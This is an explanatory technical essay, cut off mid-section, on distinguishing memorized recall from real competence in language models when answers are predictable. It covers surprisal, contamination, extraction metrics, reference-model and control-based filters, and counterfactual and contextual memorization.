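# Telling Recall from Competence in Language Models When the Right Answer Is Predictable

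## Why does a correct answer not show whether a model remembered it or worked it out?

A language model is a computer program that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and computer code, adjusting its internal numbers until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example that after "Mary had a little", a model might give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, although "the" is a very common word.

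A model can predict a token correctly because it stored the passage or because it learned, from thousands of other passages, a rule that yields the same continuation, and the training procedure does not distinguish the two. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the optimal solution to the training task, taken literally, is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Real models fall far short of that, and they predict unseen text nearly as well as their training text, so they must be doing a good deal besides memorizing. But when a model produces a correct program, solution or proof, the answer alone does not show whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

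Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare the problem to an exam on which two students both score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other by using the answer key. Nobody can tell from the scores which student did which, and with a language model, outsiders usually cannot inspect what it was trained on either. The problem is worse for programs and proofs. Two competent programmers writing a short function for the same job may well write nearly the same dozen lines, while two people writing essays on the same subject will write different essays. So even a word-for-word match with a published solution can prove very little about whether the model remembered it.

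The *context* is everything available to the model before it answers: the prompt, the problem statement, and the files it can read. The *target* is the text whose origin is in question, such as a published proof or the accepted fix for a bug. *Recall* means producing a target because it, or a near copy, was in the training data. *Reconstruction* means producing a training text correctly because it follows from the context, without needing to have stored it. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. *Competence* is the ability to answer new instances of a kind of task correctly, whether or not the model has seen any particular one. Because competence is a property of a model across many tasks, while recall is the cause of one particular output, a single correct answer can't establish competence even if its origin is known.

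### How far the context fixes the answer

Whether a match proves anything depends on what else the model might reasonably have written. Information theory has a measure for this. The *surprisal* of a target, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 P(\text{target} \mid \text{context})$$

where $P$ is the probability that a model gives the target. A certain target has a surprisal of 0, a target with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the surprisals of the tokens simply add up.

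The *target entropy* of a task is the average surprisal of its correct targets, weighted by how often a competent solver would write each one. If competent programmers are equally likely to write any of eight versions of a function, the target entropy is 3 bits. If the function has only one sensible version, the entropy is close to zero, however long the function is.

The clearest low-entropy case is a prompt asking a model to count from 1 to 1000, which Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*. The answer is a thousand numbers long, but once the model has settled on commas or spaces, the rest is fixed. Any model that can count will write it, whether or not that exact string was in its training data. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) had already noticed this example in *Rethinking LLM Memorization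 through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, because a measure that treats a text as memorized when a much shorter prompt can elicit it will also flag counting. They put such prompts in a "gray area" and set them aside, which was reasonable because their concern was copyright in creative works. Ghosh and colleagues object that using the label risks mistaking learned skill for memory. The objection seems right for code and mathematics, where much of the subject falls in the gray area.

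Names are at the less predictable end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a bug-fixing task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and call the function something else. The name is not random, so a good guesser might come up with it, but the context does not determine it.

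The higher the surprisal of a text, the more strongly its appearance can support recall. Suppose a model that has stored a text always reproduces it, and a model that has never seen it produces it with probability $2^{-s}$, where $s$ is the surprisal in bits for that second model. If the text appears in a model's output, the odds that the model recalled it rise by a factor of at most $2^s$. The factor is 1.07 for a surprisal of 0.1 bits, which is almost no evidence. It is 8 for 3 bits and about a billion for 30 bits.

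We have to compute $s$ with a model that was not trained on the target, because storage lowers surprisal just as predictability does. In 2018, Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and then computed the surprisal of that sentence and of every other version of it with a different number. The planted sentence had the lowest surprisal, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a version that differs by one digit. Nine random digits carry about 29.9 bits, and no model trained without the planted sentence could do better than that on average, so the low figure does demonstrate storage here. Low surprisal does not always demonstrate storage, however. As the same paper points out, any decent model of English should assign lower surprisal to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse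 battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

### Four cases

We can sort every correct answer by whether the target, or a near copy of it, was in the training data and whether a competent solver could derive the target from the context.

| | Derivable from the context | Not derivable from the context |
|---|---|---|
| **Seen in training** | Recall or reconstruction; the output does not show which. Example: the standard proof of a textbook theorem | Recall. Example: the planted nine-digit number |
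| **Not seen in training** | Evidence of competence. Example: the sum of two long numbers that no page contains | Luck, or an answer that reached the model by another route |

We can confidently attribute a correct answer to recall only when the answer could not be worked out, and to competence only when the model had not seen it. Published solutions to programming and mathematics problems can mostly be worked out and have also been seen by the model, so we can't confidently draw either conclusion from them.

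The bottom right cell should be nearly empty, and any answer placed there has probably been misclassified. Angulo and colleagues describe one common way this happens, in which a model working as an agent with access to files finds the fix in the version history of the code it is supposed to repair. Strictly speaking, the model copied the answer from its context, which is neither recall nor skill at fixing bugs.

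Neither question has a sharp yes or no answer. Whether a model has seen a problem depends on how similar a training example must be to count. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is public, for equivalents of the problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data held a function that does the same job under a different name, but it calls itself on each inner list, while the MBPP solution uses a stack. No text-matching filter would pair the two, yet learning to write one is enough to solve the other. The search found at least one such equivalent for every problem in MBPP, so a strict reader and a lenient reader will fill in the table differently.

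Whether an answer is derivable also depends on who is deriving it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What is 2^100?", whose answer is 1267650600228229401496703205376. A solver that can reliably multiply long numbers can work out all 31 digits from the question, but to any other solver they might as well be random. A model that gets 2^100 right and 2^97 wrong has very likely memorized the first answer. Ghosh and colleagues give a human example, in which an English speaker and a German speaker both memorize a German paragraph. The German speaker needs less memory to recite it, because they can work out many of the words from grammar and meaning. Likewise, a strong prover may be able to derive a proof that a weak one cannot, so a task's target entropy depends on both the task and the class of solvers.

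### Two opposite errors

A match with training text doesn't show recall if any competent solver would have written the same thing. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how much such matches can inflate estimates of recall. They gave models the openings of passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-Neo, which had trained on the Pile, did so for 40% of the passages. GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on a different collection, did so for about 6%, mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens, and stock phrases. If GPT-Neo could have completed the same passages without having memorized them, about one in seven of its matches did not require recall.

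That fraction is rough. The sample deliberately over-represented passages that occur many times in the Pile. GPT-2's hits could also come from overlap between the two training collections, as EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-Neo, notes on a project page. The problem is probably bigger for code. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) sorted the passages that another family of models could reproduce and found reconstruction more often in code than in prose. They looked only for two very simple patterns, repetition and counting upwards, but a passage of code can follow from its context in many other ways.

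The opposite error is to count a passed test as competence when the answer had leaked. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) examined three popular sets of factual questions, each with training and test parts that were supposed to be separate. Between 58% and 72% of the test answers also appeared as answers in the training part, and roughly 30% of the test questions appeared there in slightly different words. One model, BART, scored 26.5% on the test part of the Natural Questions set, which suggests a modest ability to answer questions. But it scored 67.6% on the repeated questions and only 0.8% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training. A program that simply found the most similar training question and copied its answer scored 26.7% on the same test, slightly more than BART.

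Researchers can easily overcorrect by discarding too much evidence. If they discard every predictable match to avoid mistaking reconstruction for recall, they will miss the case where a weak model had stored a predictable proof that it could never have found itself. Excluding every test item with a published answer will also remove a good deal of evidence of real skill.

The two errors have separate histories. Privacy researchers wanted to know whether models reveal personal data. In 2018 Carlini and colleagues put one invented sentence containing a social security number into a model's training data and got the model to complete the number from its first few digits. Two years later they extracted more than 600 verbatim training passages from GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. Nobody can derive a stranger's phone number from context, so a match was practically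 proof of memory, and treating it as such did little harm. Researchers who build benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) worried instead that test items would end up in ever larger training sets. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an attempt to remove such items by searching the training data for shared runs of thirteen words. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and the researchers had to drop several benchmarks because almost all of their content was in the training data. Both errors are possible in code, mathematics and formal proof, where answers are widely available on the web and can also be worked out from the question.

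A model can also both remember an answer and be able to work it out, just as a student who has memorized a proof may also be able to derive it. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that in models that had memorized noisy training examples, the internal components that carried the general rule appeared to be a subset of those that produced the memorized answers, as if memorization had built on the general rule. In experiments with artificial languages, Ghosh and colleagues found that by the time a model performed best on unseen strings, it had already memorized some of its training strings, and in one language nearly all of them. The survey *SoK* (2023) notes that nobody has drawn a clear line between memorization and generalization.

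Knowing a subject includes remembering some things. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions multiplication tables, which children learn by rote although a rule generates every entry. A programmer can't deduce that Python's built-in sorting function is called `sorted`, and a mathematician who uses a remembered theorem in a new proof is doing ordinary mathematics. By a strict reading of the table, then, nearly every correct program contains some recall. A claim about competence depends on whether the model remembered the tools or the finished answer.

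## How can predictable text be kept from counting as memorized?

Most studies of memorization use the test that Carlini and colleagues ran on GPT-Neo in 2022, in which a model receives the start of a training passage (the *prefix*) and must continue with exactly the text that follows (the *suffix*). They call a string $s$ *extractable* with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contain $s$ directly after some $k$-token prefix $p$, and the model produces $s$ when given $p$ and always picking its most likely next token. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable.

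The definition caught on largely because testing for extraction takes only one model and a copy of its training data. A stricter definition would compare models trained with and without each passage, which can take hundreds or thousands of training runs. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens, and much of the later work used its list of passages that the Pythia models could reproduce. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, so anyone can look up their training data.

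The definition counts text as memorized when a model gets 32 tokens exactly right, whether or not the model could have done so without having seen the passage. This is hard to do for a paragraph of a novel, but much easier for a numbered list, a phrase that repeats over and over, or the tenth of ten nearly identical lines of code, and the definition counts those too. EleutherAI objects on its project page that the definition treats repetitive text, code, and any sequence with only one true continuation as memorized.

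Carlini and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. They found that larger models could reproduce more of their training data. The GPT-2 models they used for comparison showed no such growth with size, which is good evidence that the larger models had stored more and were not just better at predicting text. The effect of prefix length is harder to interpret. Their largest model reproduced 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450 tokens. A longer prefix may help the model find a stored passage, but it also gives the model more information for predicting the rest.

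### Sorting the matches by rule

In 2024, Prashanth and colleagues tried to separate these cases by dividing extractable passages into three classes. *Recitation* covers text with many copies in the training data, such as Bible verses and software licenses. *Reconstruction* covers text that follows a simple pattern, and *recollection* covers everything else.

| Class | Rule | Passages, 70-million-parameter model | Passages, 12-billion-parameter model |
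|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | At least six copies of the suffix in the training data | 362,550 | 1,566,369 |
| Reconstruction | Fewer copies, and the text repeats or counts upwards | 30,430 | 55,114 |
| Recollection | Fewer copies and no such pattern | 18,468 | 249,733 |

A program finds the patterns by splitting the passage into words and numbers, converting numbers in formats such as hexadecimal to decimal, and looking for a cycle. The passage qualifies if every position in the cycle either stays the same or changes by a constant step. In "28-63, 28-64, 28-65", for example, the first number stays at 28 and the second rises by one each time.

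The most informative result is that the classes grow at different rates. The larger model in the table, with about 170 times as many parameters as the smaller one, reproduced over 13 times as many recollected passages and four times as many recited ones, but less than twice as many reconstructed ones. If models had to store each counting sequence separately, a much larger model should reproduce far more of them. The small increase suggests that even the smallest model had learned to count and to repeat, as the authors also conclude.

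They also report that reconstruction jumped near the end of training and suggest that the model had a breakthrough with more complex patterns. The jump looks like an arithmetic error. According to the paper's own counts, reconstruction made up 3.0% of the extractable passages 86% of the way through training and 2.9% at the end, but the paper gives the final figure as 4.10%.

That 3% also underestimates how much text the model could have worked out. The rule for copies comes first, so a counting sequence with six copies counts as recitation. Much of the code in the recollection class is also predictable. For example, one passage defines a function `mode_custom_5` that calls `customModes[5]`, then a function `mode_custom_6` that calls `customModes[6]`, which anyone could write after reading the first.

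In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tested whether the three classes correspond to different mechanisms inside the model. They used the model's attention weights, which are numbers that set how much the processing of each token draws on each earlier token. They reasoned that if the mechanisms differ, a small image-recognition network should be able to identify a passage's class from a grid of these weights. The network did poorly. Its lowest score, on a scale where 100% is perfect, was 64.7% for recollection, which it often mistook for reconstruction.

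Dentan and colleagues then tried many ways of dividing the passages. The best had only two classes of extractable text, *guess* and *recall*. A passage counts as a guess if it fits one of the old patterns or if its suffix overlaps its prefix by at least half on either of two standard measures of shared wording. With these classes and a third for text the model could not reproduce, the lowest score rose to 89.0%. For guessed passages, the network relied mostly on the model's lower layers, where the weights often link the suffix directly to matching parts of the prefix. For recalled passages, it relied on the last layers and on links between neighboring tokens.

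They conclude that the model guesses a significant proportion of extractable passages, and that memorization of text seen only a few times may be an illusion. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, takes a similar view of apparent memorization after a single exposure. The first conclusion seems sound. But the overlap rule added little, since a division using only the old pattern rule scored 87.7%. Most of the improvement came from no longer separating text by its number of copies. Also, a suffix that half overlaps with its prefix can still contain 16 tokens that the prefix does not supply. If those tokens are arbitrary, the model must have stored them, regardless of how the suffix is labeled.

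### Entropy in place of handwritten patterns

Any list of patterns will be incomplete, so a general measure of predictability is a natural alternative. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, gave models 100-token prefixes from their training data and counted the single-token edits needed to turn each output into the true 50-token suffix. They call this count the memorization score, a confusing name because 0 means perfect reproduction and higher scores mean less memorization. They dropped passages where the suffix mostly repeats the prefix.

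For single passages, the entropy of the suffix (computed from how often each token occurs in it) correlated only loosely with the score, at about 0.6. Pooling all the suffixes with the same score and computing the entropy of each pool raised the correlation above 0.9 for every model in the main experiments, and to 0.945 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The suffixes that OLMo-2 reproduced perfectly together used only about a thousand different tokens, roughly a fiftieth of the vocabulary.

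Huang and colleagues also ran OLMo-2 on questions from LiveBench, which came out too late to be in its training data, and found a correlation of 0.965 between entropy and score. Since the model could not have memorized those questions, the correlation doesn't show that low-entropy text is easy to memorize. Models seem to reproduce such text well whether or not they have seen it, so entropy explains a good part of what extraction counts but doesn't show whether any particular match was memorized. Huang and colleagues did find that the line relating entropy to score differs between seen and unseen text, and they use the differences to guess whether a whole dataset was in training. Their method wrongly labeled two of the five unseen datasets they tried as seen.

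Their entropy also differs from the target entropy of the previous section, which depends on the context. In a list of fifty different numbers in order, no token occurs twice, so the token entropy is the highest that fifty tokens can have, but the target entropy is close to zero because each number follows from the one before.

Álvarez Lucendo (2026), in *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, argues that earlier studies missed this dependence on context. He points out that Speicher and colleagues found models memorize high-entropy random strings faster, apparently the opposite of what Huang and colleagues reported. In his own experiments, models also memorized random tokens faster than ordinary language. His explanation is that the difficulty depends on how many prefix tokens a model must combine to identify the right continuation, and a random prefix is often unique after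 a token or two. He confirmed this on artificial data but could not detect the effect in natural language. The two earlier studies may also have measured different things, since Speicher and colleagues tested how fast models store strings, while a model can pass the test of Huang and colleagues by predicting text as well as by storing it.

### Why the model's own surprisal cannot be the filter

Memorized text, like predictable text, has low surprisal for the tested model, as the planted number showed. Discarding every low-surprisal text would therefore also discard the recall that researchers want to find.

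Suppose a model's training data contain a list of numbers in order and, elsewhere, a secret key of ten random hexadecimal digits. We give the model the beginning of the list and measure the probability it assigns to the next ten numbers, then give it the text before the key and do the same for the ten digits. If each number and each digit is one token, and the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, both continuations have probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$, or a surprisal of 0.15 bits. The tested model's probabilities therefore don't distinguish the predictable list from the secret key.

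We can tell them apart using a reference model that is similar to the first but was trained on neither text. It can count, so it also gives the numbers a probability of about 0.90. But it can only guess the key, and since each of the 10 digits has 16 possible values, it gives the whole key a probability of $16^{-10} = 2^{-40}$.

| | Tested model | Reference model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers in order | 0.90 (0.15 bits) | 0.90 (0.15 bits) | 0 bits |
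| Ten random hexadecimal digits | 0.90 (0.15 bits) | $2^{-40}$ (40 bits) | About 40 bits |

Morris and colleagues define what they call unintended memorization in essentially this way. It is the number of bits needed to encode a text with the reference model alone, minus the number needed when the tested model is also available. In practice they estimate it as

$$\log_2 \max\{P_{\text{tested}}, P_{\text{ref}}\} - \log_2 P_{\text{ref}}$$

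which gives 0 for the list and about 40 bits for the key.

In an artificial language, researchers can calculate the reference exactly. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes strings of six tokens from a vocabulary of 60. A model that gives every token equal probability needs 35.44 bits to encode each string. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but no particular string, needs 20.93. Learning the grammar can therefore save at most 14.51 bits per string, and a model that saves more on a string from its training data must have stored something about that string.

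Filtering by target entropy applies the same idea before the test. Researchers estimate how many bits each target carries for a competent solver who has not seen it, and they keep only targets above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 20 bits, a model that had not trained on the target would produce it at most about once in a million attempts. The estimate depends on the quality of the reference model. If that model is bad at counting and gives each number a probability of one half, the list above will appear to carry 10 bits, and the tested model will seem to have memorized it when it is only better at counting. The opposite problem arises if the reference model has seen the target. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger reference model that had trained on everything the tested model had seen and much more, so any passage that both models had stored would show no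 gap between them.

Structural rules don't need a second model, because they use only the text. The pattern and overlap rules above work this way, and so does the compression program zlib, which researchers used in 2020 to filter repetitive text out of their extraction results. But a rule detects only the kinds of predictability its designers had in mind. Zlib, for instance, is good at detecting repetition but doesn't recognize that a counting sequence such as "1, 2, 3" is predictable.

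There is another option, which is to keep the model and change the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare passages from the training data with passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training data ended. They score a candidate passage and $N$ of these controls in the same way, for example by the probability the model gives each suffix, and then compute

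$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that almost no unseen passage scores as high as the candidate. With 99 controls, a candidate that outscores them all gets 0.01. If the controls are comparable to the candidate, and researchers claim memorization only when $\hat p$ is at most 0.01, they will wrongly call an unseen passage memorized at most 1% of the time.

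The comparison substantially lowers estimates of memorization for short texts. Given Wikipedia prefixes, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not. Cooper and colleagues conclude that about 24% of the apparent extractions are false positives.

They also tested the method of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which searches for a prompt shorter than the target that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, the method finds such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. It works equally well on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model's training, so the test can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

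But the guarantee is an average over all passages of a given kind, and the false alarms are probably not spread evenly. A Wikipedia entry listing consecutive football seasons is much easier to complete than most entries, so it may beat nearly all of the controls even if the model hasn't memorized it. Researchers would need controls as repetitive as the candidate for code, and unseen theorems that are equally easy to prove for a proof. Cooper and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidate.

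### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a filter that needs only the tested model and a sample of its training data. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it stored that sentence, or because "John Doe" is a common name for an unknown person. To tell these apart, they require two conditions before they call a passage *prior-aware memorized*:

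$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

Here $P(s \mid p)$ is the probability of the suffix after its own prefix, and $P(s)$ is its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. The first condition selects passages the model is reasonably likely to reproduce. The second removes those whose suffix is also likely after many other prefixes.

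Nobody can average over every possible prefix, so Tiwari and colleagues estimate $P(s)$ from a random sample $q_1, \dots, q_c$:

$$\hat P(s) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} P(s \mid q_i)$$

They prove that the estimate is right on average and that its variance is at most $1/(4c)$. Their large experiments used 5,000 random prefixes and repeated the procedure five times. With that many prefixes, the bound allows a standard error of up to 0.007 for each run, which is of little use when the true value is one in a million. If a suffix is likely only after very rare prefixes, a sample of 5,000 will usually contain none of them, and the estimated ratio will be too high.

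The thresholds depend on the length of the suffix. For names of four tokens, $m$ is 0.01, so a suffix at the threshold would appear about once in a hundred attempts. For suffixes of 50 tokens, $m$ is 0.0001. For each model, $n$ is chosen by taking seven stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and five longer passages of generic prose, splitting each one in half, and averaging the ratios.

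The researchers checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization, which is how much a model's performance on a passage changes when that passage is included in training. They picked 50 Wikipedia passages that end in a name, with names ranging from "Starlicide", which occurs once, to "United States of America", which occurs about 500 times. For each passage, they retrained a small GPT-2 model without it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is respectable but leaves about half of the variation unexplained. The researchers recommend the ratio for ranking passages, not as a replacement for the counterfactual measure.

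They then applied the filter to two published model families, OPT and Llama. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the passages that would have counted as memorized failed the second condition. The failure rate was highest for short names. About 40% failed even in a set of passages that each occur only once in the Pile. The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which the authors take as a sign that larger models reproduce more text by generalizing.

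There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these percentages. Tiwari and colleagues warn that the result depends on $n$, that their way of setting $n$ does not guarantee any particular false positive rate, and that small models tend to compress the ratio. Highly structured data such as code also lower the ratio, because boilerplate is likely after many prefixes. Their sampling method also assumes a model trained only on web text, but most models people use have been further trained to follow instructions.

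Some of the printed scores are also puzzling. "Leon Jaworski", following "special prosecutor", scores 3.0. If that is a ratio, the name is only three times as likely there as after a random piece of web text, which is hard to believe. The scores may be on another scale.

The ratio has a more basic problem with mathematics and code. It corrects for text that is common everywhere, but not for text that follows from its own prefix. The ten numbers from the invented example have a probability of 0.90 after the numbers before them, but hardly any random passage leads up to them. If one prefix in a million does, $P(s)$ is about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ and the ratio is about a million. The stored key will also have a huge ratio. The filter could easily count both as memorized, although any model that can count would have produced the numbers.

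This is an inference from the definition. Tiwari and colleagues did not test it, but their appendices are consistent with it. The phrases that set $n$ include no counting sequences or code. A second comparison with counterfactual memorization, on artificial data, varied how many similar passages the model had seen, but not whether the suffix followed from the prefix. Several of their high-scoring examples also partly copy their own prefix. The highest-scoring name, "South Atlantic Sea Zone", comes from a line of data where "Sea Zone" has just appeared, and the longer passages include database records that repeat the same field names. Those passages also contain details that nobody could infer, so they are not conclusive evidence.

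The stock phrases have the same property to some degree. "Time and consideration" is very likely after "Thank you for your" and rare elsewhere, so $n$ may itself be large. Whether a given counting sequence passes depends on the model. Researchers who want to use the ratio on code should probably combine it with an overlap rule or a reference model.

### Testing recall on details that cannot be inferred

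All of these filters also discard real recall of predictable text. If the tested model in the invented example had memorized the list of numbers, its probability and the reference model's would both still be 0.90, and the gap would still be zero. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that failing to clear their test's threshold is not evidence against memorization. Researchers should therefore not count the texts that a filter removes as evidence of competence, because they do not know whether the model recalled those answers or worked them out.

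Where possible, it is better to look for recall in the parts of a document that cannot be predicted from context. Suppose a published solution to a programming exercise contains a short loop that any competent programmer would write, and above it the comment "thanks to Marek for spotting the leap year bug". For a model that has not seen the file, the loop might carry 2 bits of information and the comment 60. A tested model that reproduces the comment has almost certainly seen the file or a copy of it, while reproducing only the loop is almost no evidence of that. Unusual variable names in code and the names of intermediate lemmas in a proof can also reveal recall. With mathematics problems, researchers can give a model the first part of a question and see whether it writes the rest, since even an excellent mathematician could not guess the numbers in the second half.

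A passage can contain much less usable detail than its length suggests. One passage that Prashanth and colleagues classify as recollection comes from a software project file and contains two long hexadecimal identifiers that look random. Random digits would be ideal for this purpose, but the 22 visible digits of the second identifier match the first in all but one place. Once the first identifier is in the text, a model can copy 21 of those digits from it, and the remaining digit carries at most 4 bits.

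A positive result on such details is also limited evidence. A model that reproduces Marek's comment has stored at least that part of the file, but it may still have been able to write the loop without that memory. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a model can forget a comment and remember the idea of the solution.

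## Would the model have given the same answer without having seen it in training?

Whether a model needed Marek's file in order to write the loop is really a question about another model, one that trained on everything except that file. The most direct way to answer it is to train that other model. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorization* of a training document $x$ as

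$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is that model's accuracy on $x$, the share of tokens in $x$ that it predicts correctly given all the tokens before them. The first average covers models that trained on $x$. The second covers models that did not, and it serves as a *counterfactual baseline*, an estimate of how well a model would have done without training on $x$.

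This definition gives derivable answers a low score without a list of patterns. Suppose models that trained on a textbook proof predict 98% of its tokens correctly, and models that did not train on it predict 95%. The score is 0.03, because nearly everything in the proof follows from its opening lines and other mathematics. For a page of random digits, the two figures might be 98% and 10%, for a score of 0.88.

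As with the filters, a low score doesn't show that the model worked out the answer. The score measures how much the exposure helped, which is usually what people want to know when they suspect leaked answers have inflated a test result.

To measure the effect of training on a single document, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, roughly 100 of the models had trained on it and 300 had not, so the same 400 models yield a score for every document in a collection. A single pair of models differing in one document would not be enough, because chance differences between training runs swamp that document's effect, and every document would need its own pair. The method took 1,200 training runs, with models of only 112 million parameters. Training a frontier model 400 times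 is impractical, which is largely why shortcuts such as the prior-aware ratio of Tiwari and colleagues exist.

The scores were mostly as one would hope. A press release written in capital letters scored 0.65, and an automatically generated article about stock options, one of many that differ in little more than the company and the prices, scored 0.036. Some very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them never learned them. On average, the models predicted 47.6% of the tokens in news articles they had trained on and 31.1% in articles they had not, so the average score must have been around 0.16. But these models went through their data 60 times, and a model trained on each document only once or twice would show a smaller gap.

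The definition underestimates recall of answers that appear in many places. Among news articles with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that the score fell as the number of duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Suppose ten websites publish the same solution to a problem, and each copy has a 75% chance of being left out of a model's training data. A model trained without one copy has only a 7.5% chance ($0.75^9$) of having missed the other nine. Each copy will therefore score close to zero, even if every model reproduces the solution from memory. To measure recall of a widely published answer, researchers have to leave out all of its copies together.

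### The best a model could do without the item

Ghosh and colleagues argue for a stricter baseline. A model that trains on a string will usually predict it better, at any given moment, than a model that does not. But the second model may catch up later by learning the language from other strings, in which case the first model only got there sooner. They therefore compare the model with the best result that training without the string ever reaches, and call the excess *contextual memorization*. If $L_{\text{with}}(e)$ and $L_{\text{without}}(e)$ are the losses on the string after $e$ passes through the data (loss is average surprisal per token, apart from the choice of units), the score is

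$$\frac{\min_{e'} L_{\text{without}}(e') - L_{\text{with}}(e)}{\min_{e'} L_{\text{without}}(e')}$$

or zero if that is negative. The corresponding counterfactual score uses $L_{\text{without}}(e)$ from the same pass in place of the minimum. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Passes | Loss without the string | Loss with the string | Counterfactual score | Contextual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
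| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

After 5 passes, training on the string has only helped the model learn sooner what it would have learned anyway. After 20 passes, the model trained without the string has become worse at predicting it because it has begun to memorize its own training strings, and this inflates the counterfactual score. Ghosh and colleagues state as a lemma that contextual memorization never starts earlier or scores higher than counterfactual memorization, since the minimum loss can never exceed the loss at any particular pass. The distinction matters most when a model trains on the same data many times. If the loss on unseen text keeps falling until training ends, as it may when a model trains on a huge collection once, the minimum is the final loss and the two final scores are equal.

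Ghosh and colleagues tested the measures on artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings by applying rules with fixed probabilities. In one experiment, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with and without each of three strings, one common, one less common and one rare. By the usual kind of test, which counts a string as memorized once its loss drops below a fixed threshold (here 0.2), the model memorized the common string after 6 passes, the less common one after 10 and the rare one after 12. Counterfactual and contextual memorization both reversed the order. The common string shares most of its rules with other strings, so a model can predict it well without having trained on it, and the model that did train on it takes longer to beat that baseline. The exact order depends on the language, and they report an exception.

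The choice of measure also changes which language looks memorized. By the contextual measure, the model had memorized nearly all the strings in a high-entropy language by the time it performed best, and a smaller share in a low-entropy language. By the fixed threshold, it had memorized none of the strings in the high-entropy language and nearly all of them in the low-entropy one, where strings are easy to predict anyway. Larger training sets made the model better at the language and lowered contextual memorization, but more strings passed the fixed threshold.

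The models in these experiments were trained repeatedly on small datasets, so the exact shares may not hold for large ones. But code probably resembles the low-entropy language more than the high-entropy one, so a fixed threshold would exaggerate recall in code.

Measuring contextual memorization also requires retraining the model for every string. Ghosh and colleagues avoid most of this retraining by substituting an unseen string that the grammar generates about as often as the original, after checking that the error is small. For a mathematics problem, the substitute would have to be an unseen problem that is equally easy for the model to learn from the rest of its training data. Nobody knows how to choose such a substitute reliably outside an artificial language.

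### What removal leaves behind

Any such baseline depends on what researchers count as leaving an item out. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every document and kept the 50-token sequences where it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did this for 151,598 sequences. The researchers then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

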